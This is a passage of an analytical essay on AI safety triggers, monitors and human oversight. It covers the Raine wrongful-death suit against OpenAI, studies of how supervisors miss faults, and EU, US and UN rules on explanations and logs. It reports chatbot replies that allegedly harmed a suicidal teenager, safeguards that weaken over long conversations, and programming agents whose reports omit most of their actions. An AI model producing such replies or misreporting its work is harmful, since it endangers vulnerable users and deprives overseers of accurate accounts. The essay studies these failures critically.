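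The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. This figure is harder to interpret, because a message that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. The content of the replies matters much more than how often they mention suicide, and a score for the user's messages does not measure that content.

### OpenAI's defence and its tests

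OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in its November 2025 response, the company called the death a tragedy and told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company also cited messages in which he described having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company also argued that he broke usage policies, which forbid using the product for self-harm.

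The two sides' figures are compatible. ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times in conversations with 377 flagged messages and still have written dangerous things in between. The court will have to consider what else ChatGPT wrote and whether that contributed to the death. The usage policy is relevant to legal responsibility but is weak evidence about safety, since terms of service are unlikely to restrain a person in crisis.

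OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness on the day the parents sued. In a blog post that the complaint quotes, the company wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at first but, after many messages, give an answer the safeguards should have prevented.

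The parents connect this with how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model their son used. They cite a later OpenAI document in which GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests. It scored 73.5% on a newer test that used conversations of several turns. The newer test was also meant to be harder in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a perfect score on single prompts gave little assurance about months of daily use. Boeing's simulator tests had a similar defect, because they presented the fault without the conditions in which pilots would meet it.

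### Routing sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower reasoning model, even if the user had selected a different one. It also introduced parental controls. When the software detects that a teenager with a linked account may be in danger, trained staff review the case and can alert the parents.

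Routing is an activating gate in which a learned monitor detects distress and gives control of the reply to another opaque policy, so its value depends on how well the second model responds. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated version of its default model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. By OpenAI's own standards, the model's behaviour improved substantially, but it still went wrong in 9% of these deliberately difficult cases.

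OpenAI explained that routing works message by message and that the switch to another model is temporary. This creates the same problem with stopping as in the insulin example. A person may send an alarming message and then ask a question that looks ordinary but is dangerous given what they wrote earlier. If the monitor scores the second message as harmless, the original model may answer it.

A simple rule of stopping every flagged conversation might be a bad one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may have nobody else to talk to at that moment, and an abrupt refusal could leave them worse off. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's early instructions required a refusal. The parents allege that in May 2024,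 to keep people using the product, the company replaced that requirement with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and not to end the conversation.

A narrower limit on the system's authority would avoid this choice between refusing and carrying on as before. Once the monitor had given several messages a high score, the system could keep talking with the user but block information about methods, explain how to reach human help and send the case to a trained reviewer. The limit would stay in force until a reviewer lifted it, even if later messages scored low. On the complaint's figures, it would have applied long before the photograph that scored 0%. It would not guarantee safety, because a learned classifier would still have to recognise information about methods in the replies, and some harmful replies contain none. For example, a message that encourages a teenager to hide his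 distress from his parents would need a separate check.

Knowing more about the trigger would have helped very little, since the alleged problem was that it led to no effective action. A trained person who read the replies quoted in the complaint could have recognised them as dangerous without understanding GPT-4o's internal workings. An explanation of the policy might have helped OpenAI predict which long conversations would go wrong, but tests with long conversations could have given much of the same warning.

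### The state of the litigation

*OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), from the legal news service MLex, reports that a San Francisco judge granted a petition in February to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The Raines' suit is one of the 12, according to the court's order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had taken over and approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

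More suits followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four new private cases that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to join the group, and separate suits by the attorneys general of eight states. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products. They also point out that some guardrails are easy to get around.

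The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases at the start of December, when the families' litigation was still under way. The plaintiffs' claims about what the monitor recorded and what OpenAI could have done with its flags therefore remain allegations. If the cases reach trial, the logs could show whether the flags existed at the time, who could see them and which part of the system was supposed to act on them.

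## Does knowing the trigger help the people who supervise the system?

Designers often count on a person to catch what the software gets wrong. A nurse supervising the insulin network can see the two high readings that made it take over, but her job is to notice a dangerous dose. The 737 MAX crews had a similar task and only seconds to do it.

An ideal experiment would explain the trigger to some supervisors and the policy to others, then include some faulty interventions and count how many supervisors in each group catch them. Such experiments appear to be rare. Most research on supervision varies something else, so it provides only indirect evidence about triggers.

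### Messages from a braking car

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, came fairly close to testing this. They put 64 students in a driving simulator whose car braked by itself when debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard nothing.

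Koo and colleagues call the first message "how" and the second "why". The "why" message gives the trigger. The "how" message announces an action but doesn't explain the policy behind it, including how hard the car will brake or what it will do if the obstacle moves. The experiment therefore compared the trigger with an announcement, and no participant learned how the car chooses its actions.

The messages had a significant effect on only one of six measures of safe driving, the number of times drivers ran over the edge of the road. Drivers who heard only that the car was braking did this 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Knowing the trigger seems to have helped drivers make sense of the braking announcement, but hearing only the trigger ("Obstacle ahead") was no better than hearing no message. The significant result is fragile, because each group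 had only 16 drivers and a standard correction for testing six measures would leave it just short of significance.

Drivers rated the car higher on a scale that combined qualities such as "helpful" and "reliable" when the message included the trigger. Drivers who got the full message drove most safely but also had the most negative feelings. Koo and colleagues suggest that it gave them too much to process at once. They report no faulty braking, so the study can't show whether a driver who hears "Obstacle ahead" would notice if the car braked too hard or braked for a shadow.

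Other experiments on handing control back to drivers have looked at timing and attention. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) varied the traffic and the driver's side task, but the request to take over always came seven seconds before the car would have hit something ahead. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) varied the time available and the type of display.

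In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) instead varied how the system intervened. Of 83 people in a racing simulator, 58 drove with one of two safety systems, and the rest had no help. Both systems used the same neural network to judge how close the car was to leaving the track or hitting another car. One took over completely at the last moment, while the other made the smallest correction to the driver's steering and pedals that it calculated would keep the car safe.

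Drivers with the second system felt more in control, even though it intervened 30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the first. Someone who knew only how often each system intervened would probably have guessed the opposite. The comparison didn't test explanations, and the two systems also intervened at different moments, so the effect can't be attributed only to how they intervened.

### Mistakes in a transparent model

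If knowing the trigger isn't enough for supervisors, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives some reason to doubt that showing them the policy as well will help. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see the model's formula and others saw only its answers, but the model's answer for each apartment was the same.

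The simplest formula used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who could see it were the best at predicting the model's prices. But the researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to match the rest of the country, gave the same result.

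The gap disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms largely removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the figures in the formula distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the first two experiments, people may also have stuck too closely to the high price they had just worked out from the formula.

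Predicting a model and catching its mistakes are therefore different skills. A nurse who could calculate the network's next dose exactly might still fail to notice that it was wrong for this patient. But the participants were members of the public recruited online, and an experienced nurse would know much more about insulin than they knew about property.

The formula did help the researchers themselves. They saw that it weighted bathrooms heavily and used this to find apartments it would misprice, which they say would have been much harder with a black box. This fits Rudin's view that readable models make errors easier to find, at least for someone with time to look for them. It is much less clear that the formula helps a person who has to judge one case after another.

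The result doesn't apply directly to triggers. A threshold of 180 mg/dL is much simpler than a formula with eight features, so it is less likely to overload people. The warning in the fourth experiment also resembles a readable trigger, since it named a condition that the apartment met, and it made people *better* at correcting the model. Presumably it helped because the condition was related to the reason the model was wrong. Supervisors can learn from the insulin trigger that the patient's glucose is high, but not whether the dose is too large.

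### Choosing what to show someone who can take over

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, start from the supervisor's decision about whether to take control. In their set-up, a person watches a learned agent and can take over at any step. The person is in effect the backup both for deciding when to intervene and for choosing what to do after taking over.

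They take the usual description of a reinforcement-learning problem, with its states, actions and rewards, and add a cost $c$ for each takeover and a number of steps $h$ for which the person then stays in control. The agent's policy and the person's own policy are both fixed, so the team can improve only by choosing better moments to switch. It follows that a takeover in state $s$ is worthwhile if

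$$V_{\text{person}}(s) - c > V_{\text{agent}}(s)$$

where $V_{\text{person}}(s)$ is the total reward to expect if the person controls the next $h$ steps, and $V_{\text{agent}}(s)$ is the total to expect if the agent carries on for now. To estimate the second quantity, the person has to predict what the agent will do.

Nobody can study an explanation of every moment while a car is moving, so Menkes and colleagues show people a few recordings beforehand. The difficulty is choosing which ones. One of their methods trains a simple model to imitate the agent from a candidate set of recordings, then tests that model on situations outside the set:

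$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log P(a \mid s)$$

Here $D$ is a collection of other situations $s$, each with the action $a$ that the agent took, and $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the imitator assigns to that action. A high score means that the recordings were enough to predict the agent's actions in these other situations. The hope is that a set of recordings that teaches the imitator well will also teach a person.

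Researchers tested this with a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a motorway but badly in the leftmost lane, where it did little except speed up or slow down. After watching five recordings, 160 people saw pairs of paused scenes and picked the scene in which they would take over. Those who had watched a high-scoring set of recordings chose better than those who had watched a low-scoring set (p = 0.02).

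This result is encouraging but early. Every group watched recordings, so the study doesn't show how much the recordings helped overall. It tested only one of the three scoring methods that Menkes and colleagues propose, and participants answered questions about taking over but didn't drive. An earlier pilot also found that a collision in a recording could dominate people's impression of the agent, regardless of its speed and lane changes.

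Even so, a hospital could borrow the idea fairly easily. Before supervising the network, a nurse could review a few past cases in which specialists had judged its doses wrong. She still couldn't explain the network, but she would have some idea where to distrust it.

Pilots also learn in advance about Auto GCAS, the system that pulls an F-16 away from the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) reports that training and symbols on the pilot's display make the system transparent, and that knowing it was 98% reliable increased test pilots' trust. That reliability justifies more trust, but the figure doesn't help a pilot recognise the cases in which the system fails.

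### When the checks pass

People who supervise programming agents can often use a simple signal: whether the code passes its tests. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how far people rely on this signal. They had 36 people complete short Python tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults made the automatic checks fail, while others were silent, so the code still passed. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill.

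Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers had told them beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the supervisors did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again. But they carried out a targeted test or inspection that could reveal the fault in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise what they had found. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the billing fault. Someone had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the balance came to zero.

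A failed check may improve supervision only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people.

Agents also provide plans, reasoning and final reports, but supervisors don't always use them well, and the reports can be incomplete. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skip the displayed reasoning or give up on it because there is too much. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers may treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that programming agents' reports mentioned about one in eleven of the actions they had taken.

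Better presentation may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface for checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people tried both this interface and a standard display. Their accuracy was similar, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the standard one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the standard one. The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had marked as met, including those it had got wrong. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the higher confidence.

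Asking for approval more often can make people less careful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify the weakness of "approval fatigue", in which people get used to confirmation prompts and approve actions without looking. If a system asks before every payment, its supervisors know exactly when it will ask, but knowing this doesn't make them check the hundredth payment carefully.

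People can still supervise an agent effectively without knowing how it works. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested websites designed to manipulate their users, and found that in 14 of 16 tasks people were less likely to fall for the tricks when they were supervising an agent. They judged its behaviour against their own idea of how to do the task, and often stopped it when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling down to read them. However, some participants missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen.

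*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising such agents. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the choice of strategy had more effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on how well they could correct them.

### Does a readable trigger create false confidence?

It is plausible that a clear trigger makes supervisors overconfident, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The concern is that someone who understands why a system stepped in may feel that they understand the system, and so watch it less closely.

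The most direct support is the rise in confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured, but their interface explained the agent's work rather than its trigger. They also had only 12 participants, and the uncertainty is wide enough that the true effect could be close to zero. Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that worked without checks, so their participants may simply have been confident people. Participants were nearly as confident when they missed a fault as when they fixed it, so confidence, whatever its cause, is a poor guide to whether supervision has worked.

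Some results point the other way. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw an eight-feature black box. The second experiment did not reproduce this difference, and people who saw the formula did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments in either experiment. Koo's drivers had a better opinion of the car when they knew the trigger, but they did not drive worse.

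I think the claim is a reasonable hypothesis, but none of these studies tested it. They give more support to a narrower worry, that people check whatever is easy to check and may not look where the fault is. This could happen with a readable trigger, which is very easy to check.

A hospital could test the stronger claim by explaining the threshold to half of its nurses and telling the other half only that the network was in control. Both groups would review the same doses, some of them dangerous, and rate their confidence in each decision. If the first group was more confident but caught no more of the dangerous doses, knowing the trigger would have given it false confidence. The test would need nearly 400 independent judgements of dangerous doses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% at the usual level of significance.

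## Do regulators ask for the trigger, the behaviour or both?

Regulators have had to write rules without waiting for experiments like this. Some rules require a record that a system intervened, some require reasons for a decision, and some require evidence of what a system does once it has control. What a rule requires depends largely on whom it protects. A rejected loan applicant needs grounds for a complaint, while an airline passenger needs the aircraft to fly safely.

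### The right to an explanation in EU data law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A company can still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents or a contract makes it necessary, but it must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information when they collect the data.

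For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of a person's own case or only a general description of the system. The GDPR mentions an "explanation of the decision reached" only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding by itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has largely settled the question in two cases about credit scores.

In the first case, C-634/21, a bank had refused a loan after receiving the applicant's score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency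 could decline to give one on the grounds that the bank had made the decision, and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a €10-a-month phone contract. A mobile operator refused the contract to a woman, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that, contrary to the assessment, suggested very good credit.

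The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It connected this right to Article 22, because people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The word "actually" matters because CK had already received an explanation that didn't match what had happened to her.

### Would disclosing the cut-off score be enough?

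Suppose the phone company had told CK that it accepts customers who score at least 500 and that she scored 430. The cut-off is an understandable rule, but unlike the insulin trigger, it is applied to the output of the opaque model, as is the threshold on the probes that monitor Gemini's users. CK would know why a score of 430 led to a refusal, but not why she got that score.

This would almost certainly fall short of the ruling. The Court requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their personal data the system used, and a cut-off doesn't show that. It also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the result of the actual assessment. After the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency can't avoid this by saying that someone else set the cut-off. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Court treated the credit assessment as a decision in its own right.

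Disclosing the whole model wouldn't be enough either. An expert in the Vienna proceedings thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data are treated the same. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The complexity of the model doesn't excuse the company from providing an explanation.

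As a middle option, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell her that she would have scored 510 if she had lived at her address for two more years. It could work this out by running the model again with a different address history, without understanding how the model works internally. Unlike the output of a surrogate model, this would be a fact about the system that made the decision.

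Companies can't withhold everything by calling it a trade secret. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases. A company that objects to disclosure must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A regulator may therefore learn much more about an opaque model than the customer does.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

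The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, added another right. Article 86 lets people ask an organisation that uses certain high-risk AI systems to explain the system's role in a decision about them and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person relied on the system's output but made the final choice.

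A bank could describe the system's role by saying only that the software calculated a score and an employee refused everyone below 500. This explains the trigger, but it is unclear how much the bank must add about the score. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard should guide how courts read Article 86. It warns that without official guidelines the right to explanation could become "a purely formal obligation".

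Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, according to the current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page, *Article 86*. BEUC says the GDPR therefore takes precedence when both would apply. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that the relevant law for credit scoring is now Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, and they can also ask the lender to review the assessment.

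It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the EU postponed parts of the AI Act but kept its general application date of 2 August 2026, and Article 86 was not among the postponed parts. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A court could find that the right already exists for any listed system, or that no system legally counts as high-risk before then.

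The right wouldn't help a patient who wanted to know why the insulin network chose a dose. Annex III covers uses such as credit scoring and hiring, while the network would fall under the rules for medical devices.

### What American lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. This rule comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders cannot satisfy it by telling applicants that they "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

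The official commentary on the regulation describes how a lender can find the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for payment history and 20 for length of employment, while people who only just passed average 50 and 30. The shortfalls are 20 and 10 points, so payment history is the main reason.

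The commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants. If their averages are 45 and 38, the shortfalls are 15 and 18, and length of employment becomes the main reason. Both answers are correct, but the applicant would get different advice about what to improve depending on which one the lender gave. A neural network has no fixed points for each factor, so lenders need a method such as SHAP to divide the score among the factors. SHAP also measures each factor's influence against a reference group, so the main reason can still change with the choice of group.

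The commentary treats automatic refusals differently. If a lender rejects everyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy as the reason. The trigger is then a full explanation, because no opaque model contributed to the decision. For other refusals, the lender only has to name a factor, not explain how or why it counted against the applicant.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders can't use a model if it is too complex for them to give accurate reasons. A later administration can withdraw such guidance, but the regulation itself has no exception for complex models.

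### Do technical explanations meet these duties?

Górski doubts that the usual technical explanations give people what the law promises. A bank might tell an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. The applicant can't become younger, and the figure doesn't show whether the bank was entitled to count age against them. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the customer learns nothing useful. Górski proposes reading the right to an explanation broadly, so that the bank must also justify its decision under the law.

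A justification would help someone challenging the use of age, but it couldn't replace an account of what the model did. A lender could write a lawful justification for a refusal that its model had based on something else. Courts need both, as CK's case shows. "Equal weighting" of her data sounds like an acceptable principle, but it didn't explain the refusal.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her she would have got the loan with $14,000 in her account. She saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34.

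The bank's statement can be true and still mislead her. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for an applicant with data $x$, and let $t$ be the cut-off. The bank has found one set of data $x_C$ for which $f(x_C) \ge t$. The applicant probably assumes that a larger balance would work too, which means that

$$f(x_C + \lambda e) \ge t \quad \text{for every } \lambda \ge 0$$

where $e$ stands for an increase of one dollar in her balance. She also assumes that being two years older won't matter. A complicated model may satisfy neither assumption. It could accept a 32-year-old with $14,000 but refuse the same person with $15,000, or refuse her at 34.

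Günther and colleagues propose that companies add an "explanation card" with the limits within which the advice holds. They built one from a decision tree they had trained on German credit records. The applicant learns that she needs at least 100 Deutschmarks in savings and that the advice holds only as long as she doesn't open a checking account. A customer or regulator who saw this strange last condition might well ask why the bank uses such a model.

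The card would give the applicant a more accurate idea of how the model behaves near her case. But a decision tree is fairly easy to analyse, so this example doesn't show how wide a range a bank could guarantee for a large neural network. If the range were tiny, she would at least know not to rely on the advice.

A company may also lack the records it needs to explain a decision. Piernot and Jankov point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, thresholds or configuration. If the supplier has since replaced the model, it may be impossible to rerun the disputed case. The company then can't honestly tell the customer what would have changed the result.

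### Logs and oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act sets separate design duties for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation. A log of every time the insulin network took over would meet part of this duty, but if it left out the doses, nobody could use it to spot a dangerous pattern in them.

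Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that let the organisation using them interpret their output. The instructions must state the accuracy developers found in testing and the known circumstances in which the system may cause harm. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so an opaque decision policy isn't illegal.

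Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that enables supervisors to understand the system's limits, notice faults, disregard its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. But the article doesn't itself require a trial in which supervisors have to catch faulty outputs, which would be the best evidence that the oversight works. Other articles require testing of the system, including for accuracy and robustness.

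None of these duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

| System | When Articles 12 to 14 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
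| Systems already in use before those dates | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if unchanged |
| Machinery | Through new requirements in machinery law, due by 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Through the rules for each industry, which must take the requirements into account |

These articles might therefore not apply to a hospital that installed the insulin network in early 2028 and never changed it significantly, unless it was a public hospital. Medical-device law would still apply, including its requirements for clinical evidence.

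### Who was driving?

UN Regulation 157 (2020) covers cars that can keep their lane and distance on a motorway without constant supervision by the driver. Of the rules here, it requires the most detailed record of triggers. The car must log when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, when it starts and ends an emergency manoeuvre, when it begins a manoeuvre to reduce risk because the driver hasn't responded, and when it detects a collision. Each entry has a time and, where relevant, a reason, such as a system failure or the driver leaving the seat.

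This log is meant mainly to show whether the car or the driver was in control, and a record of triggers is enough for that. It would be much less useful for working out what the system did wrong. If the Cruise taxi had kept only such a log, investigators might have seen that it detected a collision and then started a manoeuvre, but not that it was dragging someone.

Regulation 157 therefore has separate rules on behaviour. In the original text, one of them applies when a slower car cuts in from the next lane. If the other car's movement was visible for long enough, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is greater than

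$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term comes from the same physics as the 42.8-metre braking rule, with braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes reach full force. If the automated car is closing at 10 m/s, it must avoid every such collision with more than about 1.18 seconds to spare, which is a gap of 11.8 metres.

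A testing authority can check this on a track without knowing whether the car uses a neural network. The authority must also assess the manufacturer's safety analysis and its description of how the system controls the car. But no passenger or other driver has a right to an explanation of why the car braked.

### What aircraft makers must disclose

After the 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Makers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about the design, operation, purpose and possible failures of any system that, without a command from the crew, can operate a function needed to control the aircraft or change its path or speed. They must also report any handling problem that would break the rules if software didn't correct it. Both requirements cover MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX.

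This covers much more than the trigger. For MCAS, it would have included the restarts and the effect of a failed sensor. The manufacturer must submit a safety assessment and report important information it discovers later. The law still depends on honest disclosure, but it gives the FAA a clear right to the information that Boeing's technical pilots withheld.

It is harder to list the ways a neural network can fail than the ways ordinary code can, because the network's mistakes may follow no pattern that engineers can describe in advance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on this problem, and its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes two purposes of explanation. Engineers and accident investigators need enough detail to find out why a system produced a result, sometimes long afterwards. Pilots need much less detail, but in time to act on it.

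EASA also accepts that developers may not be able to make a system's inner workings clear enough. They can then reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as monitoring the network's output and switching to a conventional backup. This is a fallback gate, as in the Simplex architecture. The concept paper is non-binding guidance for systems that assist or work alongside people. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

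### Counting crisis referrals

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. Operators must have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of these referrals to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year.

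On its own, the number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a chatbot protects people. Suppose that in one year, users express suicidal thoughts in 1,000 conversations with one operator's chatbot, which makes a referral in 90% of them. Another operator's chatbot has 3,000 such conversations and makes a referral in 30%. Both operators report 900 referrals, but the first chatbot made no referral in 100 conversations and the second made none in 2,100. A rise in the number could mean better detection, more users or more people in distress.

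The count also leaves out what the chatbot writes before and after the referral. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Those referrals would add to the total, although his parents' case concerns the chatbot's other replies.

Besides counts, SB 243 requires operators to report their procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts and preventing harmful replies, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. But a written procedure isn't evidence that a chatbot follows it. The state would learn more from the share of test conversations in which the chatbot gave a dangerous answer, particularly long ones, where OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken.

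Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are, a company's count of incidents could fall simply because its monitors detect fewer of them.

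### Banks and human review

Financial supervisors have dealt with unreliable models for much longer than most regulators. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on *model risk*, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. Banks were to check that a model's design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. They had to give this work to people with enough knowledge and independence to challenge the model. Under rules that took effect in 2024, the Bank of England also expects banks to limit a model's use when they find weaknesses in it.

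This approach combines understanding with tested performance, and a very opaque model is hard to understand. The Financial Stability Institute, which supports bank supervisors around the world, suggested in 2025 that supervisors could accept less explainability in return for better performance if banks had adequate safeguards. One of its examples concerns models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. A supervisor could set a minimum for the result, which would be an authority limit like a maximum insulin dose.

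Supervisors are also becoming more sceptical of human approval as the main safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board think it matters more that banks keep overall accountability. Experiments on supervision offer some support for this view, since people often miss faults even when they do extra checks. But accountability mostly matters after something has gone wrong, and a bank that is fully accountable for its lending model still needs a way to find the people the model wrongly refuses.

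### Should the law require tested behaviour instead?

London argues for trusting tests over explanations in medicine, and the case for replacing duties to explain with duties to test extends that argument to the law. Regulation 157's rule on cars that cut in shows that a law can set a performance standard for software. Others can try to reproduce a test result, while an explanation can be vague, hard to use or deliberately misleading. Günther and colleagues cite research in which people manipulated the output of popular explanation methods, so a company could in principle give an innocent account of a discriminatory model.

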